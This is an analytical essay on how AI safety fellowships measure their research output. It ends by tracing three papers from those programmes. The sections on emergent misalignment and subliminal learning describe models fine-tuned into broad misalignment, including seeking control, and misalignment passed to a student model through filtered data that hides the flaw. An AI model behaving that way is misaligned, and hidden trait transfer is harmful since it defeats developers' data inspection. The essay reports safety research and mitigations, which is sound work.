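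Once the extension begins, conference deadlines set much of the schedule. In 2024, the NeurIPS deadline was 22 May, in the eighth week of the extension, and the deadline for an ICML interpretability workshop was a week later. MATS found that these dates tended to shape what fellows focused on. Fellows suggested adding soft deadlines and fitting project scope to conference dates, and MATS said it was considering this. Conference dates are useful because neither fellows nor mentors can move them, whereas internal dates usually slip.

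MATS has built more frequent checks into its newest and longest programme, the Residency, which supports experienced researchers for 6 to 24 months. According to MATS's *How it works*, residents work in blocks, and at the end of each they submit their evidence and their aims for the next block to a review panel. MATS's *Bridge, Anchor, and Incubation* gives 12 weeks as the usual interval between reviews for people moving in from other fields. A six-month extension could fit two such blocks, the first ending with a complete draft and the second with a submission. This would make it obvious by the third month if a paper was still growing.

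A quarter of MATS fellows don't continue into the extension, and they need something finished by the last week of the main phase. In week ten, most fellows can't be sure they will continue, so it would make sense for all of them to spend two or three days of the phase's last two weeks on a short write-up they could publish, with the main figure, the method and a list of what remains unchecked. Fellows who get the extension can turn it into the outline of the paper. If they leave for a job two months later, a co-author can use it to continue the work.

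## Measuring what a programme produces

People deciding whether to fund or apply to a fellowship usually begin with the programme's own figures, most of which are totals, such as the number of papers or citations. These totals are hard to interpret without knowing how many people and projects the programme started with, how long they had, and what the same people would have produced elsewhere.

### The headline figures

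| Programme or mentor | Date | Output | People or projects behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | December 2026 | Over 215 publications, 17,000 citations and an h-index of 59 | No figure alongside |
| Anthropic | Call closing January 2026 | Over 80% of fellows in previous cohorts produced papers | No cohort sizes |
| LASR Labs | Call closing September 2026 | Three main-conference papers at NeurIPS 2025 and a best paper award at an ICML 2025 workshop | No number of teams |
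| Neel Nanda | August 2025 | Over 30 MATS papers, and 15 papers at top conferences | 50 people mentored in three years |

In January 2026, MATS reported more than 160 papers and 7,800 citations. By December it had about a third more publications and more than twice as many citations. The 55 or so new publications would need over 160 citations each to account for the whole increase, so older papers probably received many of the new citations. The citation count would still rise next year even if MATS admitted nobody.

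The h-index is the largest number h for which h publications have at least h citations each. An h-index of 59 means that at least 59 MATS publications have 59 or more citations, but fewer than 60 have 60 or more. If MATS has 215 publications, at least 156 have fewer than 60 citations, although the average is about 79. A few very successful papers raise the average, so an applicant shouldn't expect a typical project to match it. Comparing each paper's yearly citations with those of similar papers from the same year would be more informative.

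Even the number of fellows is hard to determine. In its call for the winter 2026 cohort, MATS said it had supported more than 450 researchers, but in its call for the following summer it gave the number as 446. MATS may have used different definitions in the two calls.

### What the totals leave out

Fellows often write papers together. If eight out of ten fellows work in pairs and each pair produces one paper, the programme can truthfully report that 80% of its fellows produced a paper, even though there are only four papers. Anthropic's call features three past projects, each credited to at least two people. Anthropic's figure also covers papers whether or not a conference accepted them.

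Shared authorship can also make a programme look less productive than it is. Nanda's 30 papers from 50 people work out to 0.6 papers per person. But his fellows usually work in pairs, so 30 papers would provide about 60 first or joint first authorships. Almost everyone in his recent cohorts has published at least one conference paper as first or joint first author. A funder who wants to know how much research a grant buys should count papers, while an applicant who needs a publication should count the people who got one.

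Many of the 30 papers in Nanda's figures were too recent to have finished peer review in August 2025, so the figures don't imply that conferences had a 50% acceptance rate for them.

Programmes also rarely list the projects that produced nothing. Thomas-Walters (2026), in *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, puts a LASR cohort at 12 to 16 people, which would make three to five teams. If LASR's three NeurIPS papers came from one cohort, at least 60% of its teams got a paper into the main conference. If they came from two cohorts, the share was between 30% and 50%. The difference would matter to applicants, but the announcement is consistent with both.

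Some of the papers would have appeared without the programme. Nanda leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind and would presumably publish without fellows. A few of his fellows had written several good papers before they joined. If a fellow takes on a project that the mentor would otherwise have given to a colleague, the field gains less than a whole paper. This probably doesn't always happen, since a mentor with an hour or two a week couldn't run all these projects alone.

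Different programmes can also count the same person's work. Chris Clay collected more than 600 profiles from nine fellowships for *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* and found that over 10% of fellows went on to another fellowship. If both programmes count everything their alumni publish, a funder who adds up the totals would count these fellows' later papers twice.

### Papers per fellow

In its summer 2026 call, MATS reported 446 fellows and more than 150 papers, so the rate is:

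150 ÷ 446 ≈ 0.34 papers per fellow

That is about one paper for every three fellows. The share of fellows who published could be higher or lower than a third, because several fellows can share a paper and one fellow can write more than one.

The figure of 0.34 papers per fellow covers more than the twelve-week main phase, because most fellows continue into the extension. If three-quarters of a cohort stay for another six months, the average fellow has about 31.5 funded weeks. Spreading 0.34 papers evenly over that time gives 0.13 per twelve weeks, or about one paper for every eight fellows.

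Even this second rate is only a rough guide. Earlier extensions were shorter, so fellows had fewer funded weeks than the calculation assumes. Some authors also finished their papers in unpaid time after leaving, and some recent fellows had barely started writing when MATS counted. A fellow may have nothing publishable after twelve weeks and a good paper after thirty, so the 0.13 would be a poor forecast for a programme that ended at week twelve.

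### How the figures change with time

A better measure follows each cohort separately. *Do application features predict post-program publications?*, part of the unsigned analysis of MATS selection from May 2026, does this with a tracker of alumni publications. It covers 382 fellows from the winter 2023–24 cohort to the winter 2026 cohort, and 215 of them (56%) had at least one publication. (These 215 are people. That MATS now reports the same number of publications is a coincidence.)

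Only 12 of the 87 fellows in the winter 2026 cohort had published, but the cohort had finished the main phase weeks earlier. Excluding that cohort, the share of fellows who had published rises to 69%. A funder who compared the newest cohort with an older one would mostly be measuring how much time each had been given to write.

The tracker also seems to list extension fellows separately. It puts 75 of the 96 people from summer 2025 under a second code, close to the share who normally continue. Over the four older cohorts, 75% of those under second codes had published, compared with 59% of the others. The extra months surely helped some of them, but MATS picks extension fellows partly for promising projects, so the gap of 16 percentage points isn't a reliable measure of the extension's effect.

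### What alumni report

In early to mid-2024, MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programmes, which ran from winter 2021–22 to summer 2023. It got 72 replies, a response rate of 46%. Of those who replied, 68% had published alignment research during or since the programme. The most common publication was a post on LessWrong, a discussion forum popular with AI safety researchers, so the 68% shouldn't be compared with a count of conference papers.

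The response rate implies that MATS surveyed about 157 alumni, and more than half didn't reply. Of the 72 who did, 49 (68%) had published. If none of the rest had published, the true share would be 31%, and if all of them had, it would be 85%. The answer is probably somewhere in the middle, but 68% could be too high if successful alumni were more willing to reply.

MATS also asked what difference the programme had made to publications, and 78% answered that theirs "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without it. That figure combines two different answers, and someone who chose "possibly" may think it quite likely that they would have published anyway. Some thought MATS had sped up their publication, 10% by more than six months and 14% by one to six months. Only 8% thought it had made the work much better.

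Thomas-Walters points out that 30% of alumni said they would have taken part without a stipend. People that motivated might have entered the field without MATS, but they would still have needed a supervisor, and 72% of alumni rated mentorship as the most valuable part of the programme or a significant part of its value. Willingness to work unpaid is therefore better evidence that someone would have entered the field anyway than that they could have written the same paper.

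A few alumni described what they gave up. One thought they would have become a better engineer by staying in their job, where the technical problems were harder. Another complained that writing a research proposal and preparing a five-minute talk took quite a bit of time away from research.

A later survey, which MATS ran in the third quarter of 2025, allows a comparison between cohorts. *Where do MATS alumni go?*, another part of the unsigned analysis, reports results for 106 of the 123 respondents. Alumni chose whether to take part, and the analysis gives no response rate. The table shows their answers beside the tracker data, combining the main-phase and extension codes for each cohort.

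| Cohort | Survey, late 2025: any publication | Survey: paper at a top conference | Tracker, May 2026: any publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2023 | 7 of 10 | 3 of 10 | Not covered |
| Winter 2023–24 | 10 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 33 of 51 (65%) |
| Summer 2024 | 17 of 23 (74%) | 10 of 23 (43%) | 57 of 75 (76%) |
| Winter 2024–25 | 22 of 30 (73%) | 9 of 30 (30%) | 56 of 73 (77%) |
| Summer 2025 | 12 of 33 (36%) | 6 of 33 (18%) | 57 of 96 (59%) |
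| Winter 2026 | Not covered | Not covered | 12 of 87 (14%) |

Older cohorts tend to report more publications, though not always. The effect of time is clearest in the summer 2025 cohort. About a third of its respondents had a publication just after the main phase ended, and the tracker found one for 59% of the cohort by the following May. The two figures don't cover exactly the same people, but a rise of that size over about eight months is plausible, given that most of them were in the extension.

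In the winter 2023–24 cohort, all ten survey respondents had published, compared with 65% of the 51 people in the tracker, which suggests that alumni who had published were more likely to reply. For the next two cohorts, the survey and the tracker agree closely. But the tracker counted papers for several months longer, so more successful alumni may still have been more likely to reply.

There are other reasons to treat the unsigned analysis with some caution. It counts a blank answer as a "no", which lowers the rates. According to its summary, alumni credit connections and a stronger CV more often than better skills, but in its table skills come first, with 32 mentions to 30 for a stronger CV. It also lists every respondent from the summer 2025 extension as working at a leading AI company while they were MATS fellows, so the employment figures look wrong.

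### Programmes that count what they started

Counting every project that began is a simple way to include the failures. EleutherAI, an open-source AI research group, did this for a research event it ran without a budget in August 2025. It received more than 500 applications and accepted 142 people for 12 projects. Two projects stopped after the first week, and the other ten continued to the end with 99 people still active. At least four projects led to workshop papers.

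The programme produced one accepted paper for every three projects, or about one for every 35 accepted participants, and a few more papers are under submission. Several teams kept working for months after the event, so these results reflect more than one month of work. MATS's rate per participant is twelve times as high, but its fellows are paid, work full-time and have far longer. These figures don't show which programme is the better use of a mentor's time.

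AI Safety Camp says its ninth edition began with 130 participants on 26 projects. It also published an account of each project in its tenth edition, which ran from January to April 2025. One team tested whether simple classifiers could detect deception from a model's internal activity, and submitted the work to a workshop about six weeks after starting. Another reported inconclusive experiments and got stuck training the tool it needed for the next step. Several teams produced a course, a campaign or a set of lectures, which a count of papers would leave out.

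The camp also paid for an outside assessment of whether participants went on to do research. Holton and Yagudin (2024), in *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp*, traced 101 people from three editions and found 21 who had published on AI or AI safety after the camp but not before it. They excluded papers from the camp projects and any follow-up work on them, so the count measures continued research rather than the camp's direct output.

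Holton and Yagudin then removed people who already had research experience in AI or a related field. That left eight people, or 8% of the total, whose careers the camp had plausibly redirected. In their survey, 4 of 24 respondents (17%) called the camp pivotal, but only about a tenth of participants had replied. If it was pivotal for nobody else, the share of all participants falls to 1.6%. Their final estimate was 5% to 10%.

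Yagudin attended the camp, although Holton did the investigation independently. They also acknowledge that the camp attracts people already interested in AI safety, some of whom would have started publishing anyway. Removing experienced researchers solves only part of this problem, because a beginner who was about to enter the field would still count among the eight.

### Whether the papers are about safety

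Two of EleutherAI's four workshop papers are about continuing a piece of piano music and compressing audio. These topics are reasonable for an open research event with a broad remit, but more awkward for a programme that presents itself as producing safety research. Readers of a call for the Anthropic programme argued over this issue.

A critic objected to two of the six papers from a recent round. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* shows that reasoning models sometimes do worse when they reason for longer. One section tests whether longer reasoning affects a model's tendency towards self-preservation, but the critic thought most of the paper had little to do with safety. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* introduces a way to train a model on tasks without human labels. The critic saw this mainly as a way to make models more capable, and noted that the paper presents it as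 useful for training leading models.

The critic argued that the tests don't support the usual defence of the second paper, which is that its method makes models more truthful and less harmful. The test of truthfulness, TruthfulQA, mostly checks whether a model knows that common misconceptions are false. The test of helpfulness and harmlessness consists largely of innocent requests, such as designing a sudoku puzzle, which give a model little opportunity to do harm.

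Others defended the method as a step towards scalable oversight, meaning ways for people to supervise AI systems more capable than they are. The method makes a model's answers more consistent with one another. The critic pointed out that a model with bad goals could also be perfectly consistent.

One defender largely accepted that a sixth of the papers weren't mainly about safety and that another sixth served both safety and capabilities, but thought this was a good ratio. The defender argued that research often changes direction, and that a fellow who has spent months on a project shouldn't have to hide an interesting result because it turned out to be about something else. The critic answered that applicants should at least know this beforehand, since they might have to decide whether to refuse a project.

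Readers then argued about motives. Some saw "safetywashing", the practice of presenting ordinary AI research as safety work. A defender who knew several of the researchers believed they were sincere and guessed that both papers did more good than harm. Another reader replied that sincerity doesn't rule out safetywashing, because a company's financial interests can influence what its researchers find convincing without anyone intending to mislead.

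A funder has to decide which papers to count as safety research, but doesn't have to settle the question of motives. Four, five or all six papers qualify, depending on whose judgment one accepts, so the programme's output could vary by a third. The funder could have two outside researchers classify every paper without knowing which programme it came from, using the threat model the fellow wrote down at the start, and report how often the two disagreed. An applicant can ask the mentor how the proposed project would reduce a specific risk.

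### Comparing fellows with people who just missed out

The figures so far don't show what would have happened without a programme. The most practical way to find out is to follow applicants who narrowly missed a place. Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist new to AI safety, proposes a regression discontinuity design, which compares applicants just above and just below an admission cut-off. If the two groups are nearly alike, a jump in later results at the cut-off is probably due to the programme.

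Some evidence supports that assumption. Thomas-Walters cites a senior researcher who rated 60 junior researchers early on and revised the ratings later. The average rating barely changed, but individual ratings changed a lot, with a standard deviation of 1.37 on a ten-point scale. A half-point difference between two applicants therefore means very little.

Thomas-Walters would mainly measure whether people work full-time on AI safety 18 months after the admission decision, with publications as a secondary measure. A study of research output should put publications first. Both outcomes are largely public, so evaluators wouldn't depend on rejected applicants answering a survey. They would need consent or another proper legal basis to use applicants' scores, because people submitted them to get a place.

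The MATS waiting list could serve as a comparison group. According to the unsigned selection analysis, 63 people were on it for summer 2026. Evaluators could compare them with the 63 lowest-ranked people who got in. If about half of everyone eventually published, the evaluators could detect a difference in publication rates of about 25 percentage points, at the usual 80% power and 5% significance level. Detecting a 10-point difference would take nearly 400 people in each group, so several rounds or programmes would have to combine their data.

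The design is harder to apply at MATS than it sounds, because individual mentors make the final choices and there is no single cut-off score. Evaluators could instead compare the last person each stream accepted with the first it turned down. Some of those turned down will join another fellowship or work with the mentor informally, as several people from Nanda's trial did, so the comparison would show how much MATS adds beyond the next best option. That may be what a funder wants to know.

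A near-miss study would also show the effect only for people near the cut-off. Someone who works with ML4Good, an organisation that runs AI safety courses, objected that a course for 15 people exists mostly for the best three, who may achieve more than the other 12 together. Applicants that strong don't narrowly miss a place, so the study would have no one to compare them with. When another reader raised a similar point, Thomas-Walters argued that the best applicants are also the most likely to succeed without help. Either could be right, and a near-miss study wouldn't show which. It would still help a funder decide whether to pay for ten more places.

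Choosing fellows by lottery would give stronger evidence of what a programme produces. One reader suggested that, for one round, MATS choose at random among its best applicants. Kidd objected that mentors volunteer their time, insist on choosing whom they work with, and are harder to find than fellows. He also thought that the most important results take 6 to 18 months to appear, which is a long wait if very powerful AI may be only a few years away. A small lottery might avoid most of these problems. A mentor who can't choose between two candidates for the last place loses almost nothing by tossing a coin, and the toss gives evaluators a fair comparison.

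### Comparing lengths and mentors

A near-miss study measures the combined effect of mentor, money, colleagues and time. To isolate the effect of length, a programme would have to vary it and keep the rest the same. It could randomly assign streams to ten or fifteen weeks, offer both groups the same chance of an extension, and count papers 18 months after the start. Counting from the end would give the longer streams five extra weeks to produce papers.

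Existing differences in programme length offer weaker evidence. MATS's autumn round is two weeks shorter than its others, but it also has different mentors and conference dates. Pivotal's move from nine to fifteen weeks in January 2027 is a bigger change, but comparing its papers before and after would mix the effect of the extra weeks with the effects of better coding agents and a different group of applicants. Evaluators could partly correct for those other effects by measuring how much output changed over the same period at programmes that kept their length.

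Studying mentors could show whether fellows add to a mentor's output or replace part of it. Evaluators could count each mentor's papers, both with and without fellows, before and after they began mentoring. They could then compare the change with that of similar researchers who never mentored. If a mentor goes from four papers a year to seven, three of them with fellows, the programme may have added three. If the total stays at four, the fellows probably took over work that the mentor would have done with someone else. However, mentors may volunteer in years when they have more ideas than time, which would make the programme look better than it is.

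Nobody appears to have published any of these comparisons for an AI safety fellowship. Thomas-Walters checked 17 talent programmes, including MATS, LASR and the Anthropic Fellows Program, and found that none had a comparison group or followed up with rejected applicants. Only two reported a response rate for the survey behind their claims, and none had chosen its measures of success before a cohort began.

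Kidd said that Coefficient Giving has done several detailed investigations of MATS's impact but never shared them, so outsiders can't tell whether any included a comparison group. ML4Good published its own assessment in response to the audit and plans to add a comparison group for its next cohort.

An applicant can ask a prospective mentor for a list of every project the mentor supervised about 18 months ago, including the ones that produced nothing. Most papers from those projects should be out by now, and the list will usually be short enough to read in an evening. A funder can ask a whole programme for the same list and make it a condition of the grant.

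## Papers traced from first idea to later checks

The histories of individual papers give some idea of which parts came from the fellowship itself, which totals can't show. A LASR Labs team produced *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024), and two fellows in Neel Nanda's MATS stream led *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Turner, Soligo and colleagues, 2025). *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025) came from the Anthropic Fellows Program. All three were chosen because other researchers took them up, so they can't show how often such projects succeed.

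### Feature absorption (LASR Labs)

The 2024 LASR Labs programme ran from 1 July to 20 September. Participants spent the first week weighing about 12 projects, which left 11 weeks to write and submit a paper. David Chanin, James Wilken-Smith, Tomáš Dulka and Hardik Bhatnagar formed a team under Joseph Bloom to study sparse autoencoders.

Bloom probably supplied much of the research question. According to MATS, he had been one of Nanda's fellows and had written SAE Lens, a software package for working with sparse autoencoders. In 2023, he and Matthew Watkins had studied how much information a language model contains about the letters in its words. The LASR project combined his interests in sparse autoencoders and spelling.

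A language model receives text as tokens rather than individual letters, but it can usually name a word's first letter. This task makes a good test because the answers are easy to check. Anyone can confirm that "short" begins with S, but there is no list of right answers for a concept like deception.

At each token, the model's internal state is a long list of numbers. A sparse autoencoder learns a dictionary of directions, called latents, and rebuilds each state from a few of them. Researchers hope that each latent stands for one recognisable concept. The team worked with Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, and found the latent that best matched each letter. They compared each of these latents with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the right answers. None of the sparse autoencoders did as well as the probes.

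For example, one latent seemed to detect words starting with S, with an F1 score of 0.81. (F1 combines the share of detections that are right with the share of S-words the latent catches, and 1 is perfect.) But it did not fire on "short", and a latent for the word "short" fired instead. This second latent pointed about a fifth as much in the "starts with S" direction as the first, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed roughly the same amount of "starts with S".

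The team then switched off the "short" latent and found that it affected the model's spelling of that word far more than any other latent did. If they removed the "starts with S" part of the latent beforehand, switching it off had no significant effect. They called this feature absorption, because the specific latent had absorbed the general one. This matters for safety work because a latent that seems to track deception could have similar unnoticed gaps.

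Chanin and colleagues posted the first version on 22 September 2024, two days after the programme ended, and a fourth version eight days later. The paper already described the discovery, named it and gave a way to measure it. The team had tested more than 200 sparse autoencoders from Gemma Scope, a collection that Google DeepMind published in August, during the programme. Training that many themselves would have been a separate project.

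The September paper covered only one language model and one design of sparse autoencoder. Chanin and colleagues suspected that absorption came from the pressure to use few latents. They expected a toy model could show this, but they hadn't built one. They also ran out of time to try a possible remedy. A NeurIPS 2024 workshop accepted the paper in this period.

The later, expanded version adds a sixth author, Satvik Golechha, along with two more language models, other sparse autoencoder designs and the missing toy model. The toy model's data contains four artificial features. Feature 0 appears in 25% of examples and the other three in 5% each. When the features appeared independently, the autoencoder recovered all four perfectly. The team then let feature 1 appear only alongside feature 0, as "short" appears only alongside "starts with S". The latent for feature 0 then stopped firing whenever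 feature 1 was present.

The autoencoder does better on its training objective by becoming harder to interpret, because training penalises the total strength of the latents it uses. If both features are present and each has its own latent firing at strength 1, the penalty is 2. A single latent that stands for both features together can rebuild the same state at strength 1, which halves the penalty and loses no accuracy. If every direction in the dictionary must have the same length, the combined latent has to fire at √2, or about 1.41, which is still less than 2.

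Chanin and colleagues presented the paper as an oral at NeurIPS on 4 December 2025. This is presumably the oral that LASR advertises among its three NeurIPS 2025 papers. In the twelve-week round, they produced a preprint that a workshop would accept. They did the work behind the stronger claims later, presumably outside the program, since LASR has no extension. LASR's record at NeurIPS 2025 is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that one round is enough to produce a main-conference paper.

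SAEBench, a set of tests for sparse autoencoders, later improved the measurement. The original metric depended on switching latents off, and it stopped working after layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B because the model had already moved the spelling information to another token. *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025) explains that SAEBench measures each latent's contribution directly, so it works across layers. Chanin and Bloom helped write SAEBench, according to ML Anthology's *Chanin, David*, so this improvement isn't wholly independent of the original project.

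The explanation has held up, with limits. *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) shows mathematically that when concepts form a hierarchy, training can settle into a solution with absorption. In its example, one latent represents "Border Collie" and another represents only the remaining dog breeds. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, is more cautious about the proof that absorption lowers the training loss. The proof covers an idealised case in which all features are equally strong and at right angles to one another, and it compares only one family of solutions, so it doesn't establish that the best possible solution has absorption.

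According to the same review, the average absorption rate in the original tests reached about 0.35, meaning that in the worst cases absorption affected about a third of the words that the probe classified correctly. The rate rose with larger dictionaries and with stronger pressure to use few latents. The review also notes that a dictionary can describe the model correctly even if it differs from the list of features a researcher had in mind. On that view, absorption is a problem for people who read the labels, but not necessarily a mistake about the model.

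Spelling is an odd test case, as readers said when the paper came out. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) extends the test from first letters to families of concepts in GPT-2, an older model. *HiPACE* (2026) tries to predict when absorption will happen, but uses "absorption" to mean almost the opposite: one latent for "fruit" replaces separate latents for apples, bananas and pears.

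*HiPACE* gives the sparsity penalty at which this becomes worthwhile:

λ = α² × k ÷ (k − 1)

Here, k is the number of specific concepts present, and α is the size of the detail that distinguishes each from the family. The formula compares the total penalty for one shared latent, which is λ plus α² of lost detail per concept, with the penalty for separate latents, which is λ each with no lost detail. With three concepts and α = 0.5, the shared latent has the lower penalty when λ exceeds 0.375. The formula doesn't apply to the "short" example, so anyone comparing absorption results has to check which kind of absorption each paper measured.

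### Emergent misalignment (MATS)

Turner and Soligo's paper built on a discovery that another team had made by chance. *Emergent Misalignment*, by Betley, Tan and colleagues, reports that the discovery came from an earlier project on whether models can describe behaviour they have learned. The team fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to write insecure code, which means they trained the finished model further on a smaller set of examples. When they asked the resulting model whether it was aligned with human values, it answered no. It also gave alarming answers to questions unrelated to code.

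Betley and colleagues posted this work in late February 2025. The effect was hard to study, because an open model needed 32 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) to show it reasonably well, and even then about a third of the model's answers were incoherent. Edward Turner and Anna Soligo, working with Nanda and others, set out to make better model organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately give a flaw so that they can study it.

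Turner and Soligo replaced the insecure code with three sets of bad advice, on medicine, finance and extreme sports. Models trained on these gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions up to 40% of the time and stayed coherent 99% of the time. The effect appeared in three model families, in models with as few as 0.5 billion parameters, and even when they trained only a single rank-1 adapter.

A rank-1 adapter is about the smallest useful change to a layer. A layer's weights form a grid of numbers, and the adapter adds another grid, built by multiplying one column of numbers by one row. For a 5,000 by 5,000 grid, researchers train 10,000 numbers instead of 25 million. With so few trained numbers, they have a much better chance of finding what changed.

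In a companion paper, Soligo, Turner and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter model with nine such adapters. They found that different misaligned models converged on similar internal representations, and they extracted a direction in the model's activity that corresponds to misalignment.

Turner and Soligo posted the paper on Friday 13 June 2025, before the cohort's main phase, which MATS scheduled to start the following Monday. Nanda had closed his applications before MATS opened the general ones on 19 March. The fellows therefore most likely did the work during his exploration phase, including its closing sprint, and in the weeks before the main phase. This is an inference from the dates, and they might have started some of the work earlier.

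The pair's preprint came less than 16 weeks after Betley's. They could move quickly because Betley and colleagues had already found the effect and published questions for testing it. Fine-tuning a small model is also quick, so the pair could try many versions. The paper is a good example of what a sprint can do with a recent, reproducible result, though it doesn't show that a sprint can find such a result from scratch.

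During the main phase and the months after it, the pair had time for the harder question of why models learn to be generally bad when they could learn only to give bad medical advice. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (Soligo, Turner and colleagues, 2026) reports that a model can learn just the narrow task, but that the general solution appears to be more stable and more efficient, so ordinary training tends to find it first. Experts asked to predict the original result had failed, which Soligo and colleagues take as a sign of how little researchers understand about how models generalise. Soligo gave a seminar on the work in November 2025, and the paper appeared at ICLR 2026, about ten months after the first preprint.

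Later work has mostly confirmed that the model organisms do what Turner and Soligo claimed. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) tested the medical, finance and sports versions on 168 questions from outside the training topics, eight times each. The models gave misaligned answers 26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3% of the time, respectively. These rates are below the original paper's 40% peak, but the two papers used different questions, so the gap doesn't mean much.

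The same study measured whether fine-tuning made a model favour a fixed misaligned answer over an aligned one. All three versions shifted towards the misaligned answer in nine of ten validation pairs. But the medical version wrote the misaligned answers, so the test partly measures whether the other two came to prefer its style of bad advice.

Why it happens is less settled. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) argues that fine-tuning activates a persona, a pattern of character that the model already contained. The paper starts from a control in Betley's work. When Betley and colleagues presented nearly identical insecure code as material for a security course, the broad misalignment largely disappeared, so the model must have been learning something about the intent behind the code.

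Its evidence comes from experiments that blocked or added that pattern. Blocking it in the model's activity throughout fine-tuning cut the misalignment rate from 27.7% to zero. Adding it to a model that had never been fine-tuned raised the rate to as much as 45.4%. Blocking it in the weight updates instead changed almost nothing. The study also found that spreading a fixed amount of bad data over more topics made the broad misalignment worse.

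This account may be compatible with Soligo and Turner's. If a bad character already exists in the model, adopting it could well be easier than learning a narrow exception. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues offer some support for both in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026). They tried different training schedules to steer a model towards a narrower solution, but none did clearly better at a similar training loss. They could also use a model's activity before fine-tuning to predict how it would answer particular questions afterwards.

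But *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes the cause as still contested. It accepts, citing Turner and Soligo's papers, that the effect is robust across model families, sizes and training methods, down to single rank-1 adapters. The rival explanations make different predictions, but each is based on a different mix of data and models, so the existing results can't show which is correct.

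It also reports earlier evidence that the flaw varies with the training data. Models trained on insecure code tend to seek control and violate privacy, while those trained on bad advice tend to recommend harmful things directly. Turner and Soligo's cleaner models are therefore a convenient but inexact substitute for Betley's. A fellow who studies only the medical version may learn more about bad advice than about misalignment in general.

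### Subliminal learning (Anthropic)

The first cohort of Anthropic's programme was due to start in March 2025 and run for six months. Alex Cloud and Minh Le were fellows in that cohort. Sam Marks of Anthropic and Owain Evans, who works outside the company, jointly supervised their project. They posted the paper *Subliminal Learning* on 20 July, about four months into the programme.

In the best-known experiment, Cloud and Le told a model, called the teacher, that it loved owls and then had it continue lists of numbers. They removed any output that wasn't just numbers and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model, called the student, on the rest. The student named the owl as its favourite animal about 12% of the time before this training and about 60% of the time afterwards, although the training data never contained the word "owl".

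In a second experiment, which matters more for safety, Cloud and Le used a teacher that had become misaligned through training on insecure code, and filtered out numbers with bad associations, such as 666. The student still gave misaligned answers to nearly 10% of ordinary questions, compared with less than 1% for students of normal teachers. AI companies often train models on other models' output, so a developer could in principle pass on a flaw that nobody could find by inspecting the data.

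This project also had a head start. Evans and two other authors had helped discover emergent misalignment a few months earlier. That work gave the fellows a misaligned teacher model and a way to test for misalignment. Cloud had already been through MATS and written a paper there. Mentors normally pitch the projects in the Anthropic programme, so the research question may have come from Marks or Evans, but the fellows could equally have shaped it.

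The paper also contains a theorem. As *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) summarises it, one small enough training step on any output from the teacher moves the student's weights towards the teacher's. A simplified version of the argument takes a few lines:

- Teacher and student start with the same weights, and a small change d turns the original model into the teacher.
- On any set of prompts, a small change in the weights changes the outputs by roughly J times that change, where J is a matrix that depends on the prompts. The teacher's outputs therefore differ from the student's by about Jd.
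- Training the student to shrink the squared difference moves its weights in the direction JᵀJd.
- The overlap between this movement and d is d · JᵀJd = |Jd|², which can't be negative.

The student therefore never moves away from the teacher, whatever the prompts are about. The argument depends on a shared starting point, which fits the finding that the effect mostly disappeared when teacher and student came from different models. But it gives only the direction of movement, so we can't tell from it how far the student will move or whether it will start naming owls.

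Later researchers filled in much of that gap. Zur and colleagues proposed early on that certain numbers are entangled with certain animals, so making a number more likely also makes the animal more likely. Schrodi and colleagues then found that the effect persists when training uses only tokens without such links. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, recount both results and propose a different mechanism.

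A steering vector is a list of numbers that researchers add to a model's internal activity to push its behaviour in some direction. Blank and Bhatia found that the instruction to love an animal acts on the teacher much like one. They computed the vector as the average difference between the teacher's activity with the instruction and without it. The student picked up almost none of the preference when they removed this vector while the teacher was writing its numbers. It still picked up the preference when they dropped the instruction and added only the vector.

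The student learned a similar vector of its own. Undoing this change removed more than half of the new behaviour, which is strong evidence for the mechanism, though something else may also contribute. The explanation also predicts which traits will transfer. For each of 16 animals, Blank and Bhatia checked how well the vector alone could change the original model's preference, and then whether a student learned that preference from numbers. In one of the three models they tested, the correlation between the two was 0.75. Vectors for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs had no effect on the preference, and students didn't learn those preferences either.

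These results narrow the original claim. Some traits don't transfer, and in Blank and Bhatia's experiments the effect appeared only with low-rank adapters, not when they trained all of a model's weights. It also didn't appear with plain gradient descent, the simplest training method, because a few parameters with very large gradients dominated the updates and obscured the signal. The more sophisticated method that most developers use scales those updates down. The theorem is about plain gradient descent, so it doesn't explain the cases where the effect is strong.

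Later work has widened the claim. Blank and Bhatia explain that transfer usually fails between different models because the models represent the same concept in different directions. But *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) cites a 2026 result by Draganov and colleagues in which traits did pass between different models when the prompts covered a broad range of subjects. Both findings may hold, since a vector can also affect ordinary text in ways that any model would pick up. If so, using a different model as the student is less of a safeguard than the first paper suggested.

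*Defence against the dark arts of distillation* adds to the evidence that the effect is general by demonstrating it on seven new tasks. It also offers a way to detect and prevent the effect without knowing in advance which trait to look for. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) studies a penalty that keeps the student close to its original behaviour during training. Liu, Dong and Fan (2026), in *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, limit how far the student can drift in the direction of the trait. In one test, this cut the transfer of malicious responses from 29.55% to 6.45%, with a small loss of accuracy on the main task.

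Cloud and Le had their main result about two months before the main phase ended, but they had more time than a MATS or LASR round allows. A twelve-week programme that started in mid-March would have ended in early June, six weeks before the preprint. Papers from September and October 2026 cite a 2026 version of the work, so formal publication probably came between five and fourteen months after the preprint.

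### Elapsed times

Times in the table run from the start of the programme where that date is known. For the MATS paper, the time runs from the release of Betley and colleagues' preprint. The fellows could not have built on the published result before then, so the true time was probably shorter.

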